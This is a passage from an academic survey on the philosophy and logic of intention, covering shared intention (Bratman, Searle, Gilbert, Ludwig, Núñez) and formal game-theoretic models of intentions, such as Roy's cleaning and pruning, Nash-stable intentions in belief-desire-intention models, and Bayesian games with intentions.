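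Núñez rejects step 1. He separates the practical question of what to do from the theoretical question of what will happen. An intention settles the practical question and often leaves the theoretical one open. Ann can make the load's rising her goal without having settled whether it will rise. Núñez also argues that she need not see herself as able to settle the practical question for Bob, since an agent can intend something without even believing that she can settle that question for herself. Infants and higher animals, for example, plausibly have intentions but no such beliefs.

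### Bratman's account of shared intention

"I intend that we J" describes one person's attitude. For a *shared intention*, Bratman requires a set of linked attitudes. In a version from 1993, Ann and Bob share an intention to J if they meet three conditions:

- Each intends that they J.
- Each intends that they J in accordance with and because of both their intentions, by way of sub-plans that fit together.
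- All of this is *common knowledge* between them: both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why the sub-plans matter. If one person plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it all purple, they do not share an intention to paint it. Their plans need not agree at first, but each must intend to make them fit together. Their reasons can differ, as when representatives of rival parties pass a law together, each for reasons the other side finds unacceptable. When the agents act, Bratman also expects *mutual responsiveness*: each keeps track of what the other intends and does, and adjusts to it.

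Simultaneous choice limits this responsiveness. Ann and Bob can adjust their plans while they are talking, but not once each chooses without seeing what the other does. If Bob changes his mind after they part, Ann will not know, so her intention does not depend on his in the way Bratman describes. His account is therefore much better suited to two people who have made a plan, and have good reason to think it still stands, than to two strangers who know only the payoffs.

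Critics also object that the account is circular. If "we J" already means that we do J together intentionally, then each agent's intention presupposes the shared activity that Bratman wants to explain. He answers by describing J in terms that leave open whether the agents are cooperating, and relies on the account's other conditions to make the activity cooperative.

This works for both games. "The load rises because both lift" is neutral, since each could lift without thinking about the other, and "both play Hi" is neutral too. Other activities are harder to describe neutrally. Ludwig (2007), in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics*, observes that a conversation by its nature requires at least two people to coordinate their responses. If nobody can describe conversing without mentioning cooperation, Bratman's account would have to assume part of what it explains.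 The charge therefore limits which activities his account covers, but the account can still be used for an action profile when we can describe each action separately.

### Ends that consist of other people's actions

Núñez goes further than Bratman and argues that an agent can intend what others do even if she does not believe she controls it and cannot predict that they will cooperate. He calls an end *social* if it consists at least partly of other people's actions, and *recalcitrant* if the agent believes she cannot control it. For instance, he intends that he and his friends get together for beers on Friday. He can invite and try to persuade them, but they may have better things to do.

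His argument has seven steps, which come down to these:

1. A state of mind that plays the functional role of an intention is an intention.
2. A certain cluster of dispositions towards an end plays that role.
3. A person can have these dispositions towards a recalcitrant social end.
4. So a person can intend a recalcitrant social end.

The cluster consists mostly of the stability, consistency and reasoning about means expected of anyone with an intention under the planning theory. Núñez adds that the person monitors progress towards her goal and adjusts her behaviour accordingly. In his own case, he will not remind a friend of a debt if he thinks this would keep the friend away on Friday, and he will send emails or make calls if the evening depends on them.

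The third premise is hard to dispute, since people do organise evenings this way. Most of the argument rests on the second. Someone who thinks that an intention includes a belief in success will object that the cluster leaves this belief out. Núñez replies that philosophers who defined intention this way would have to recognise another attitude, held by people who pursue a goal with the same settled commitment but doubt that they will reach it. He is willing to call that attitude a "practical commitment" and let others keep the word "intention". His conclusion is therefore partly about terminology, but one needs to know about the commitment to explain why Ann lifts.

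Ann can have this attitude even if Bob has no similar one towards her or the load. Núñez says that he is not giving an account of shared intention.

These dispositions are harder to detect in a game with a single choice. Suppose Ann lifts to get the load up, while another agent with the same options lifts because she enjoys the exercise. If someone asked them to distract Bob, Ann would refuse, but the other agent might agree. The payoff table doesn't include that action, though, and both agents make the same choice between the two actions it does include. To tell them apart, one has to ask what each would do if her options or their results were different.

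### We-intentions, joint commitments and shared events

Searle thinks that acting together requires a special kind of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of people in a park who run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle attributes the difference to a *we-intention*, which each dancer could express as "we are running to the shelter". He thinks this intention exists in each individual's mind, not in a group mind, but cannot be built from intentions of the form "I intend".

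Searle defends this last claim with an example of business school graduates who believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by pursuing his own interests, but they are not acting together. In his view, ordinary intentions leave out cooperation, and adding it to what each graduate intends assumes the notion one wants to explain.

Because a we-intention is in one person's head, that person can be wrong about everyone else. You may think you are helping someone push a stalled car when he is only stretching his calves before a run. According to the Encyclopedia's entry, Searle leaves open how several people's we-intentions must fit together before they share an intention. It is not enough for each person to have a we-intention, since you may intend that we go to the beach this afternoon while I intend that we work in the library.

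On Margaret Gilbert's account, two people share an intention when they are *jointly committed* to intend something as a body. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it. Each then owes it to the other to act accordingly, and neither can change or cancel the commitment without the other's agreement. She concludes that people can share an intention without having matching personal ones. Two hikers who have planned to climb to the top of a hill still share that plan even if each has privately decided to turn back halfway. The Encyclopedia's entry notes that some will find it implausible that a participant cannot withdraw alone.

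Ludwig wants to explain shared action without either a special attitude or a group agent. He starts from sentences such as "we built a boat", which have two readings:

- *Distributive*: for each of us, there is a boat-building of which that person is the agent.
- *Collective*: there is one boat-building of which each of us is an agent.

On both readings, "we" refers to the members one by one. The readings differ only in the order of "for each of us" and "there is", so the collective reading can be true without any agent besides the builders. If Ann and Bob both lift, there is one rising of the load and each of them is an agent of it, even if neither has thought of the other. For them to intend it collectively, each must intend that there be one such event with both of them as its agents. Unlike Bratman, Ludwig does not require common knowledge.

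### Belief in the others' part

These accounts don't specify how confident Ann must be about Bob. The lottery example suggests some lower limit, and the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that few philosophers of action would say that people intend to win if they put their chance at one in a million. Núñez's minimal requirement does not rule out such an intention, because buying a ticket raises the chance above zero. He could reply that a ticket holder has no progress to monitor and no further steps to take, and so lacks most of the dispositions that make up an intention.

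Even a confident agent does not have to plan as if success were certain. In another of his examples, you intend to walk to work before it rains and are 99% sure you will. If getting wet would be terrible, you still take an umbrella. Ann can likewise intend the load to rise while keeping in mind that it may not.

In 2010, Roy asked whether intentions of the form "I intend that we..." need more than *epistemic support*, which means roughly that the agent's beliefs about the others back up her intention. For such an intention to be genuine, it seems important that the other agents' intentions help to achieve it, given that she has hers. Using models of what players know and believe about one another, Roy cast doubt on whether epistemic support guarantees this help.

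In the version of the lifting game where someone pays Bob 2 for lifting, Ann may be certain that the payment will make him lift. But he would lift whatever she intended, and he may not care about the load. Her belief gives her reason to expect success, but it doesn't show that any intention of his responds to hers.

Roy also formulated a stronger kind of support that does guarantee the others' help, but he argued that it requires the agents to have too much information. He proposed other conditions that together suffice for coordination in games. For Bratman's account, this means Ann must predict what Bob will *intend*, and why, as well as what he will do.

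### A lifter who gives Bob an even chance

Suppose Ann thinks Bob is 50% likely to lift. Her expected payoff is 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 from lifting and 0 from standing still, so she lifts. She believes neither that the load will rise nor that it will stay down.

| View | What Ann intends when she lifts |
|---|---|
| Own-action condition | To lift, perhaps as a way of doing what she can to raise the load |
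| Control condition | To lift, but not that the load rise, since she has no settled expectation about Bob |
| Velleman | To lift, and at most conditionally that they raise the load |
| Bratman, on one agent's intentions | Possibly that the load rise, since she does not think it impossible |
| Bratman, on shared intention | Nothing shared with Bob, since she does not expect him to intend likewise |
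| Núñez | That the load rise, if this goal guides what she does |
| Searle | That "we" raise the load, if she lifts as her part in a joint effort |
| Gilbert | Nothing shared with Bob, unless both have openly committed themselves |
| Ludwig | To bring it about, with Bob, that the load rises |

Bratman appears twice because his conditions for individual and shared intention differ. The player of his difficult video game can intend to hit a target that he doubts he will hit, and by that standard Ann can intend that they raise the load. But his account of shared intention includes her believing that they will raise the load if she intends that they do. Núñez suggests that Bratman keeps this condition because he only wants to show what suffices for shared intention, and that the condition leaves many cases outside the account. Ludwig can allow Ann's intention at a 50% chance of success because,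 as Núñez notes, he too denies that intending something requires believing that it will happen.

Those who require this belief can say that Ann intends to *try* to raise the load. But the agent who lifts for exercise makes the same movement without trying to raise anything. Ann's lifting is an attempt to raise the load only because the rise is her goal, so "she intends to try" still relies on an attitude towards the outcome. Saying that she intends only to lift avoids this, but doesn't explain why she accepts a cost of 1 when she could have stood still at no cost.

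Núñez's account explains both Ann's choice and her doubt, and it does not need a special threshold of belief for this case either. He holds that pursuing an unlikely goal makes sense when the goal is valuable enough relative to the disadvantages of pursuing it. With these payoffs, pursuing the goal makes sense if Ann thinks the probability that Bob will lift is above 1/4. Below that, she may still want the load to rise, but she has no good reason to make it her goal.

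## Intentions as restrictions on the outcomes of a game

If Ann can intend that the load rise even though she cannot guarantee it, her intention should affect how she chooses. In Roy's model, it removes some of her actions from consideration. He lets her form an intention about a whole action profile without any agreement with Bob. The model shows what happens when two agents narrow their options in this way at the same time.

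### Three conditions on intention sets

Roy's thesis distinguishes profiles from outcomes. *A dynamic-epistemic hybrid logic for intentions and information changes in strategic games* (Roy 2009) treats the profiles themselves as the outcomes, which is simpler for the two games here. The intention that the load rise is then the set containing only the profile in which both agents lift. The intention that it stay down is the set of the other three profiles.

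An agent's *intention set* is the collection of all the sets she intends. It has to meet three conditions:

- *Internal consistency*: the collection has at least one member, and the empty set is not one of them.
- *Agglomeration*: if *A* and *B* are in the collection, so is their overlap, *A* ∩ *B*.
- *Closure under supersets*: if *A* is in the collection, so is every set that includes *A*.

In a finite game, the smallest set in the collection is again the agent's most detailed end, or simply her *end*. Everything else she intends follows from it. If Ann's end is that both play Hi, she also intends that the labels match, because the set of matching profiles includes the one where both play Hi. An agent whose end contains every profile intends nothing in particular.

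The third condition is the most doubtful. It implies that if Ann's end is that both lift, she also intends every larger set of profiles that includes this one, such as the set of profiles in which she spends effort on lifting. The model therefore treats a side effect she merely foresees as intended. None of the conditions ties her intentions to her preferences, and Roy uses a separate condition, payoff-compatibility, for that.

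### Ruling out incompatible options

Roy gives Bratman's "filter of admissibility" an exact form. An action is *admissible* for an agent if at least one of the profiles that contain it belongs to her end. *Cleaning* a game means removing every inadmissible action, along with the profiles that contain it. Each agent's end then shrinks to the profiles that remain in the game. This may make more actions inadmissible, so the agents repeat the step until nothing changes.

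Suppose Ann and Bob both intend that the load rise. If either stands still, the load stays on the ground whatever the other does, so both remove standing still from their options. The only remaining profile is the one where both lift. Their intentions therefore select one of the game's equilibria, which the payoffs alone did not do.

The filter does not use probabilities. If Ann thinks there is only a 1% chance that Bob will lift, her expected payoff from lifting is −0.96, but lifting is still the only action that fits her end. Roy mentions that a more careful agent might keep only actions that lead to her end in most cases. Without an addition like this, Ann can use the filter to find which actions fit her intention, but not to decide whether she should give the intention up.

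### How two agents can run out of options

In Hi-Lo, suppose Ann intends that both play Hi, while Bob intends that both play Lo. Bob would prefer that both play Hi, but he may have settled on Lo because he thought Ann usually played it. Ann removes Lo from her options because playing it could not lead to the outcome she intends, and Bob removes Hi for the same reason.

| | Ann's actions | Bob's actions | Ann's end | Bob's end |
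|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Hi, Lo | Hi, Lo | both play Hi | both play Lo |
| After round 1 | Hi | Lo | empty | empty |
| After round 2 | none | none | empty | empty |

After the first round, the only remaining profile is a mismatch, which neither agent intended. Both ends are now empty, which violates internal consistency, and neither agent has an admissible action in the second round. Roy discusses a case with the same structure in which the intentions are easier to understand. A husband and wife would rather be together than apart, but he prefers a boxing match and she prefers the ballet. If each intends their own preferred joint outing and acts on that intention, he goes to the boxing match and she goes to the ballet.

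The result in Hi-Lo depends on the thesis's definition of cleaning, which removes a profile if either agent's action in it is inadmissible. Roy's 2009 paper formally defines cleaning so that a profile stays if *at least one* agent's action in it is admissible. Under that definition, cleaning would remove only the profile where Ann plays Lo and Bob plays Hi, and neither agent's end would become empty. However, the paper's worked example follows the thesis's stricter rule.

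An agent who decides alone runs out of actions only if nothing she intends was possible at the start, and one round is enough to show this. In Hi-Lo, each agent's end was possible at the start but became impossible because the other agent removed an action.

The problem can take longer to appear. In the lifting game, suppose Ann intends that the load rise and Bob intends that it stay down. Ann removes standing still in the first round, but both of Bob's actions are admissible, since the load stays down if he lifts alone. Once Ann can only lift, Bob's lifting would raise the load, so he removes it in the second round. In the third round, Ann's only remaining action can no longer raise the load.

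### Taking the other agent's intentions into account

Roy proves that repeated cleaning leaves the agents with some options exactly when the game has a non-empty *cleaning core*. The core is what remains of the full set of profiles after rounds of deletion. Each round deletes every profile in which some agent's action cannot lead to that agent's end through any profile still in the set, and the rounds continue until there is nothing more to delete.

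Whether Ann's action survives depends on which of Bob's actions survive, which depends on what Bob intends. So she cannot tell from her own intention alone whether she will have any options. If some profile belongs to both agents' ends, it will survive every round, because it always gives each agent a way to reach their end. But a non-empty core need not contain such a profile, so it ensures only that the agents can go on deliberating. For example, if Ann intends a match in Hi-Lo and Bob intends a mismatch, all their actions remain admissible, although one agent is bound to fail.

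Roy's version of Bratman's requirement that sub-plans fit together is stronger, since it requires the agents' ends to have an outcome in common. This excludes the pair in which one agent intends a match and the other a mismatch. But if Ann and Bob both intend just to match, they meet the requirement and may still fail by picking different labels.

The agents can instead use a more generous filter, which Roy calls *altruistic* admissibility. An agent keeps an action if it could lead to something that *any* of the agents intends. If every agent's end is possible at the start, no agent runs out of options. In the Hi-Lo case, Ann keeps Lo because it could lead to what Bob intends, and Bob keeps Hi because it could lead to what Ann intends. Neither removes an action, so they still need some other way to choose between Hi and Lo.

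Both remedies seem to require Ann to know something about Bob's intentions. In the 2009 paper, Roy adds this information to the model with states that each specify what every agent does, intends and considers possible. An agent is *intention-rational* if her action is one she also takes in some state compatible with her intentions. He shows that cleaning, as the paper defines it, has the same effect as a truthful public announcement that at least one agent is intention-rational, provided that the agents' intentions are common knowledge. He acknowledges that common knowledge of intentions is a very strong assumption.

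Without it, such an announcement may remove the states an agent was aiming at, so that she is no longer intention-rational. Roy therefore considers a stricter standard, under which the state she aims at must also be one she considers possible. If Ann knows that Bob will play Lo, playing Hi with the intention that both play Hi meets the first standard but not the stricter one. An announcement based on the first standard may need repeating to have its full effect, while one based on the stricter standard does not.

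Roy also proposes that an agent who learns that her end is impossible drops it and takes the set of all remaining states as her new end. He describes this as forming no new specific intention. If Ann and Bob learn in Hi-Lo that they are both intention-rational, the mismatch is the only profile that remains. It becomes Ann's new end, so formally she now intends a mismatch. Roy offers the rule only as a simple starting point, and in this case it represents a result she can no longer avoid as one she is pursuing.

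### Options that differ in no relevant way

Intentions also direct an agent's attention to means. Ann may have several ways to pursue her end, and some differences between them may not affect whether she achieves it. Roy calls two of an agent's actions *means-redundant* if, whatever the others do, either both achieve her end or neither does. *Pruning* a game means grouping each agent's redundant actions and keeping one from each group. The agent can choose which one to keep in any way, for instance by preference.

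Suppose Ann can lift in two ways. Both reduce her payoff by 1 and both raise the load if Bob lifts, so they are redundant for her end. But the second way shifts most of the weight onto Bob, so lifting reduces his payoff by 5 instead of 1. Bob gets 0 by standing still. He gets 3 by lifting if she picks the first way but −1 if she picks the second, in which case he will stand still and the load will not rise. Roy gives an abstract game with this structure. Two actions that are interchangeable as means to Ann's end can lead Bob to choose differently, and the definition of redundancy does not capture this because it is applied to each of his actions separately.

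Pruning never leaves an agent without an action, but it can remove every profile she intends. She keeps a possible end only if it contains a *safe* outcome, which no agent's way of picking removes at any stage. So she has to consider both what the others intend and how they will pick.

The order of the two operations can matter too. In one of Roy's games, the agents run out of options if they clean first, but reach a profile they both intend if they prune first. The example relies on an agent who chooses one action from a group of three, but a different one when the group shrinks to two, even though the first is still available. The order makes no difference for an agent who decides alone.

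### Whether one agent's intentions must be consistent

Roy's conditions imply that some profile satisfies all of an agent's intentions. Hein Duijf, Jan Broersen and John-Jules Meyer reject this as a requirement of rationality. They argue that a rational agent can have inconsistent intentions and that an agent with consistent intentions can be irrational.

They start from Bratman's reason for requiring consistency, which is that an agent's intentions must be able to guide what she does. On their account, an intention commits her to an action that guarantees what she intends or, if she has no such action, to one that leaves it possible. Their replacement norm, *practical consistency*, requires that at least one available action meet the commitments of all her intentions.

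In their main example of rational inconsistency, Britney is in a shop where she can choose whether to gamble. If she gambles, she will win either a doughnut or a cookie, but not both. She intends to get the doughnut and also intends to get the cookie. The two intentions cannot both succeed, but this causes her no practical problem, because gambling is the only action that gives either of them a chance.

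In the opposite case, a shopper with one dollar can buy broccoli, buy cauliflower, or stake the dollar on a gamble that might win her both. She intends to get the broccoli and intends to get the cauliflower. Her intentions are consistent, because she might win the gamble. But only buying the broccoli guarantees the first, and only buying the cauliflower guarantees the second, so together they rule out every action.

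This second case depends on the requirement to guarantee success where one can. Under Roy's weaker filter, consistent intentions always leave an agent with at least one action, since if some profile satisfies all her intentions, her own action in that profile is admissible for each of them. Britney's case does not depend on that requirement, because gambling is the only action compatible with either prize.

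Similar pairs of intentions are possible in the lifting game. Suppose Ann intends to lift, for the exercise, and intends that the load stay on the ground. Both intentions succeed if Bob stands still. But Ann could guarantee the second by standing still herself, so the pair is practically inconsistent. If she intends instead that the load rise and that she lift alone, her intentions contradict each other, but the norm allows them because both require her to lift. This case is harder to accept than Britney's. If Ann could settle what Bob does by talking to him first, she would need to encourage him to achieve one intention and discourage him to achieve the other. The norm would then forbid these intentions, so whether it allows them depends on whether the game includes the conversation.

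Practical consistency and ordinary consistency are equivalent when an agent intends only her own actions, because each available action then either guarantees what she intends or rules it out. They can differ only when the result also depends on something else, such as Bob's choice.

Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, makes a smaller change. He uses a version of Bratman's two-target case, in which the player cannot hit both targets but has the best chance of winning if she shoots at both. The ordinary norm forbids her to intend two ends she believes are incompatible. Núñez's norm forbids this only if she believes that *intending* one end would prevent the other. A player who doubts her aim does not believe this, since intending to hit a target does not ensure that she will.

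Now suppose the first target is so easy that she is sure to hit it if she intends to. As far as she can tell, forming that intention would then ruin her attempt on the second target, so intending to hit both does seem irrational. Núñez models the change on a familiar point about means. In John Broome's example, a traveller has to wake at six to catch his flight, but he need not intend to wake then, because the neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning. Believing that a means is necessary does not commit him to intending it unless he also believes that the intention is necessary. Núñez claims only that the published counterexamples to the ordinary norm do not refute his norm, not that his norm is correct.

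Practical consistency has the same implications as Núñez's norm for the two targets. When both are difficult, shooting at both passes each filter. When one is easy, the action that guarantees hitting it rules out hitting the other. The norms can differ on Ann's exercise. If she thinks Bob is as likely to lift as not, she does not believe that intending to lift would make the load rise, so she does not violate Núñez's norm on that ground. She would violate it if she believed that intending the load to stay down would make her stand still.

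Neither norm solves the original problem in Hi-Lo. Ann and Bob have different ends, and each has an action that could achieve their own. Both satisfy every norm discussed here for a single agent's intentions, but their actions don't match.

### One profile under two descriptions

If an intention is a set of profiles, two descriptions that fit the same profiles express the same intention. In the lifting game, "the load rises" and "both of us spend effort on lifting" are true only in the profile where both lift. According to the model, Ann cannot intend the first without intending the second, although it seems natural to say that she intends to get the load up and merely accepts that Bob will have to spend effort.

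A theory is *hyperintensional* if it can distinguish between descriptions that are true in exactly the same possible situations. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a theory of intention has to do this. In one example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. When he agrees to treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth, but he does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them. In another, a citizen knows that the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. She intends to pay her taxes, but she does not intend her money to go to ceremonies. Both people know that the two descriptions are equivalent, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. Khaitovich and Özgün explain it by the control condition.

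Their third example has a different explanation. A customer asks a railway clerk for a ticket for train (2;13), which the clerk knows leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to hand over the ticket with the right number, but he does not intend that the customer get a ticket for a 13:00 departure. He controls both equally, but the departure time has nothing to do with the problem he is trying to solve.

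An earlier theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein already ties intentions to a *decision problem*, the practical question an agent is trying to settle. It represents this question as a division of the possible situations into alternative solutions. That blocks many unintended consequences, but it still cannot separate two simple statements that are true in the same situations. Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat a decision problem as an object with no internal structure and specify separately which statements help to solve it. An agent intends that *p* if two conditions hold:

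- *p* is true in every situation in which her intentions are satisfied.
- Bringing about *p* is at least a partial solution to her decision problem.

Consistency and agglomeration still hold. Closure under supersets holds in a restricted form, since an agent intends a consequence of what she intends only if it also helps solve her problem.

In the lifting game, Ann's problem is how to lift the load, and Bob's expense is not part of the solution. The second condition can therefore separate the two descriptions, which control cannot do because both are true in the same profile and Ann has equal control over them. But the theory does not determine which statements belong on the list of solutions, so whoever applies it to Ann must already have some idea of what she is trying to do.

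Khaitovich and Özgün's theory covers only one agent, and they leave the case of several agents to future work. Extending it to the lifting game would raise a difficulty about control. In their logic, anyone who intends that *p and q* also intends each part. So if Ann intends that *she lifts and Bob lifts*, she also intends that Bob lift, which she does not control. If she intends simply that *the load rises*, it does not automatically follow that she intends that Bob lift, even though both descriptions fit the same profile.

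None of this affects Roy's filter, which depends only on the set of profiles. Whichever description Ann has in mind, the filter admits lifting and rules out standing still. As with the agent who lifts for exercise, we can find out which description guides her only by changing the game. For example, if someone refunded Bob's cost, the load could rise without both of them paying. This would give Ann no reason to stop lifting if her aim is to get the load up.

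## Intentions as best responses to other agents' intentions

When Ann means to play Hi and Bob means to play Lo, each agent's intentions are coherent on their own but do not fit the other's. One remedy is to define rational intention so that an agent intends her part in a profile only if that part is a best response to what she believes the others intend. If Ann believes that Bob intends to play Lo, she expects 0 from Hi and 1 from Lo, so she cannot rationally intend Hi.

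As long as people do what they intend, an intention that is a best response to another agent's intention is close to a best response in the ordinary sense. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, point out that in a Nash equilibrium each player fits her action to her beliefs about the other's action. Since the actions are intentional, we can also say that she fits her intention to her beliefs about the other's intention. But when choices are simultaneous, Ann may have better evidence about Bob's intention than about his action, because she cannot see what he does but he may have told her what he plans.

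### How an equilibrium ends the regress

Whether Ann should lift depends on whether Bob intends to lift, which depends on whether he believes that she does. So she has to consider what he believes about her intention and, since he reasons the same way, what he believes she believes about his. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, describe this regress, in which each player does his part "because" the other does, and so on without end. They say it sounds related to common knowledge, but that the connection is murky.

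An equilibrium ends the regress because the answers start to repeat. If Ann intends to lift, Bob's best response is to lift, and her best response to that is to lift, as she already intended. The mismatch in Hi-Lo never settles this way. If both agents learned each other's intentions and revised their own at the same time, Ann would switch to Lo and Bob to Hi, and the next revision would switch them back.

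Aumann and Brandenburger observe that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players don't also need to know what the others know, because a Nash equilibrium requires only that each choice be best given the others' actual choices.

Their illustration has the payoffs of the Hi-Lo game. In one state, both players are rational and each knows that the other will play Lo, so both play Lo. But the first player thinks there is an even chance that the second considers her equally likely to play Hi or Lo. If he does, he should play Hi, so playing Lo is a mistake. She therefore knows what he will do but isn't sure that he has a good reason to do it.

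Players who choose simultaneously are unlikely to know each other's choices. A theorem in the same paper assumes instead that they know each other's *conjectures*, the probabilities that each player gives to the other's actions. If two players know the payoffs, the conjectures and that both of them are rational, the conjectures form an equilibrium. For three or more players, the result also requires a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information does, and common knowledge of the conjectures. Neither result explains how the players get this knowledge. An equilibrium shows which intentions can support each other, but it doesn't give Ann a first intention to reason from.

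### Beliefs, recipes and benefits

Agents often fit their intentions together without sharing a goal. For example, a man decides to watch football at home, and his wife, who dislikes football, decides to visit friends. *Intentions in Equilibrium* (Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2010) models such cases. The model belongs to a tradition in computer science that describes agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions.

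Plans enter the model as *recipes*. A recipe pairs an action with a result that the action brings about, such as taking antibiotics and getting well. An agent then has five components:

- *Beliefs*: a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them.
- *Desires*: a finite set of sentences she would like to be true.
- *Intentions*: the recipes she has chosen.
- *A value function*: a number of at least 0 for each set of desires.
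- *A cost function*: a number of at least 0 for each set of actions.

Four conditions make such an agent *weakly rational*. Her beliefs are consistent, she believes that she can carry out each recipe she has chosen, the results she intends are consistent with each other, and she does not already believe that any of them holds. None of this requires her to choose well. For that, Grant and colleagues define the benefit of a set of intentions *I*, judged by a set of beliefs *B*:

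ben(*I*, *B*) = *v*(desires that hold once *B* takes in the results of *I*) − *c*(the agent's own actions in *I*)

Only recipes that work according to *B* contribute results. The agent pays for her actions whether they work or not. *I* may include other agents' intentions, and *B* may be someone else's beliefs, so the same formula yields several notions of stability:

- *Local rationality*: each agent chooses the intentions with the highest benefit by her own beliefs, as if she were alone.
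- *Nash stability*: given everyone else's intentions, no agent could get a higher benefit, by her own beliefs, by changing hers.
- *Objective Nash stability*: the same, except that an all-knowing observer's beliefs determine the benefits.
- *Subjective Nash stability* from one agent's point of view: the same, except that this agent's beliefs determine everyone's benefits.

### An owner, an employee and a useless remedy

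In the paper's main example, a business owner wants her office to stay open, which is worth 150 to her, and wants a holiday, which is worth 50. Having both is worth 210, and going away costs 30. Her employee is ill, and the office stays open if he recovers or if she stays. Recovery is worth 100 to him. He can take antibiotics, which work and cost 20, or a homeopathic remedy, which doesn't work and costs 10. He believes the remedy works, but she doesn't.

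The table gives each agent's intention, with its benefit and the benefit of the alternative in brackets.

| Notion | Employee | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Local rationality | remedy (90, not 80) | stay (150, not 20) |
| Nash stability | remedy (90, not 80) | stay (150, not 20) |
| Objective Nash stability | antibiotics (80, not −10) | go (180, not 150) |
| Subjective, employee's view | remedy (90, not 80) | go (180, not 150) |
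| Subjective, owner's view | antibiotics (80, not −10) | go (180, not 150) |

The owner stays in both of the first two notions, but for different reasons. Under local rationality, she ignores the employee, and she cannot cure him herself. Under Nash stability, she sees that he intends to take the remedy, but she expects him to stay ill. The result from the employee's point of view assumes that he shares her beliefs about the office and her trip, but the paper does not list these among his beliefs.

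Grant and colleagues introduced the subjective notion because an agent can recognise Nash stability only if she knows what everyone believes, and objective stability only if she knows the facts. But an agent who predicts others from her own beliefs can go badly wrong. If the owner assumes her employee will take antibiotics, she leaves. But he takes the remedy, the office closes, and she gets 20 instead of 150.

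Locally rational intentions can fail to be Nash stable when agents' actions interfere with each other. Suppose two drivers each value a parking space at 100, and parking costs 10 in the easier space and 25 in the other. Each driver alone would choose the easier space, but their intentions are Nash stable only if they choose different spaces. This result requires the agents to still believe the rule "one car per space" after updating their beliefs with both drivers' intentions, which the model does not guarantee.

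### Whether stable intentions exist

Grant and colleagues prove that a set of intentions is Nash stable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of a certain game. In that game, each agent's strategies are the sets of intentions open to a weakly rational agent, and the payoffs are the benefits. If all agents have the same beliefs, Nash stability and subjective stability coincide. If the observer also shares those beliefs, objective stability coincides with them too.

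Stable intentions do not always exist. Suppose Ann wants to go to the pub unless Bob is there, and Bob wants to go only if Ann is there. If Ann goes, Bob goes too, so she would rather stay at home. But if she stays at home, so does he, and then she would rather go. An ordinary game with this structure has an equilibrium in which both players randomise, but the agents in the model cannot have randomised intentions.

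Even when stable intentions exist, they can be hard to find. Checking whether given intentions are locally rational or Nash stable is co-NP-complete. A claim of stability can be refuted quickly by presenting a better set of intentions, but no known method confirms one quickly in every case. Deciding whether a system has any Nash stable intentions is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. It requires searching both for candidates and for objections to each one. These results hold even when each logical inference and each belief revision counts as a single step. Checking Nash stability becomes fast if each agent has at most one intention, or at most a fixed number of recipes.

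### Reasoning from a supposed strategy

An agent who looks for a best response has to consider what would happen if she or someone else intended something different. Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2005), in *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios*, designed a logical operator for such suppositions. They start from a logic that describes what coalitions can enforce in a concurrent game structure. To the structure they add a record of the actions that each agent may intend at each stage. The formula

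(str*ₐ* *σ*) *φ*

means that *φ* would hold if agent *a* intended to play strategy *σ*. To evaluate it, one replaces *a*'s recorded intentions with the actions that *σ* prescribes, leaves the other agents' intentions as they were, and checks *φ* on the assumption that everyone does only what they intend.

The supposition does not change what *a* can do. If we suppose that Ann lifts and then suppose that she stands still, the second supposition replaces the first. A strategy called *any* allows an agent every available action. In the lifting game, the load is sure to rise if Ann and Bob both intend to lift, but not if Ann intends to lift and Bob plays *any*.

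The operator can express that *a*'s part in a strategy profile is a best response. This means that, when the others play their parts, for every payoff level *v*, if some strategy guarantees *a* at least *v*, her own part does too. If Bob lifts, the most Ann can guarantee herself is 3, which she gets by lifting. If he stands still, the most is 0, which she gets by standing still. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's part is a best response. Jamroga and colleagues prove that, in a traditional game tree, their formula is true of exactly the Nash equilibria. They also define versions for interactions that never end, in which an agent may want to reach a payoff at some point or never to fall below it.

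To reason about rational intentions, one combines the statement that *σ* is an equilibrium with the statement that *φ* would hold if everyone played *σ*. A computer can check such a formula in time proportional to the size of the game structure times the length of the formula. This is much easier than checking stability in the 2010 model, partly because the input here is the whole game structure, whereas in the 2010 model an agent with *n* recipes has up to 2ⁿ sets of intentions to compare. However, the logic cannot quantify over strategies, so it can express what follows if Ann and Bob play a particular equilibrium, but not what follows from every strategy that a rational Ann might intend.

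### Payoffs that depend on intentions

In both of these models, other people's intentions matter to an agent only because of what they lead those people to do. But people also care about what others expect of them, such as when they want to surprise someone or avoid disappointing them. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, show that standard Bayesian games cannot represent all such preferences. In a Bayesian game, each player's *type* captures her private information and her beliefs about the state of the world. The state does not include strategies, so payoffs cannot depend on what a player believes another will play.

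Bjorndahl and colleagues give each player an *intended* strategy and an *actual* one. The intended strategy depends on her type, and the other players have beliefs about it. The actual strategy is what she plays. Her payoff can depend on both. In equilibrium, the two must be the same, and the actual strategy must be a best response, meaning that she could not gain by playing something else while her intended strategy stayed fixed.

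Suppose Ann chooses between actions *a* and *b* while Bob only watches. She wants to surprise him, so her payoff is 1 if he assigned zero probability to the action she takes and 0 otherwise. Bob knows her type, and she is sure he does. If she intends *a*, he expects *a*, so she would do better with *b*. Likewise, if she intends *b*, she would do better with *a*, so the game has no equilibrium.

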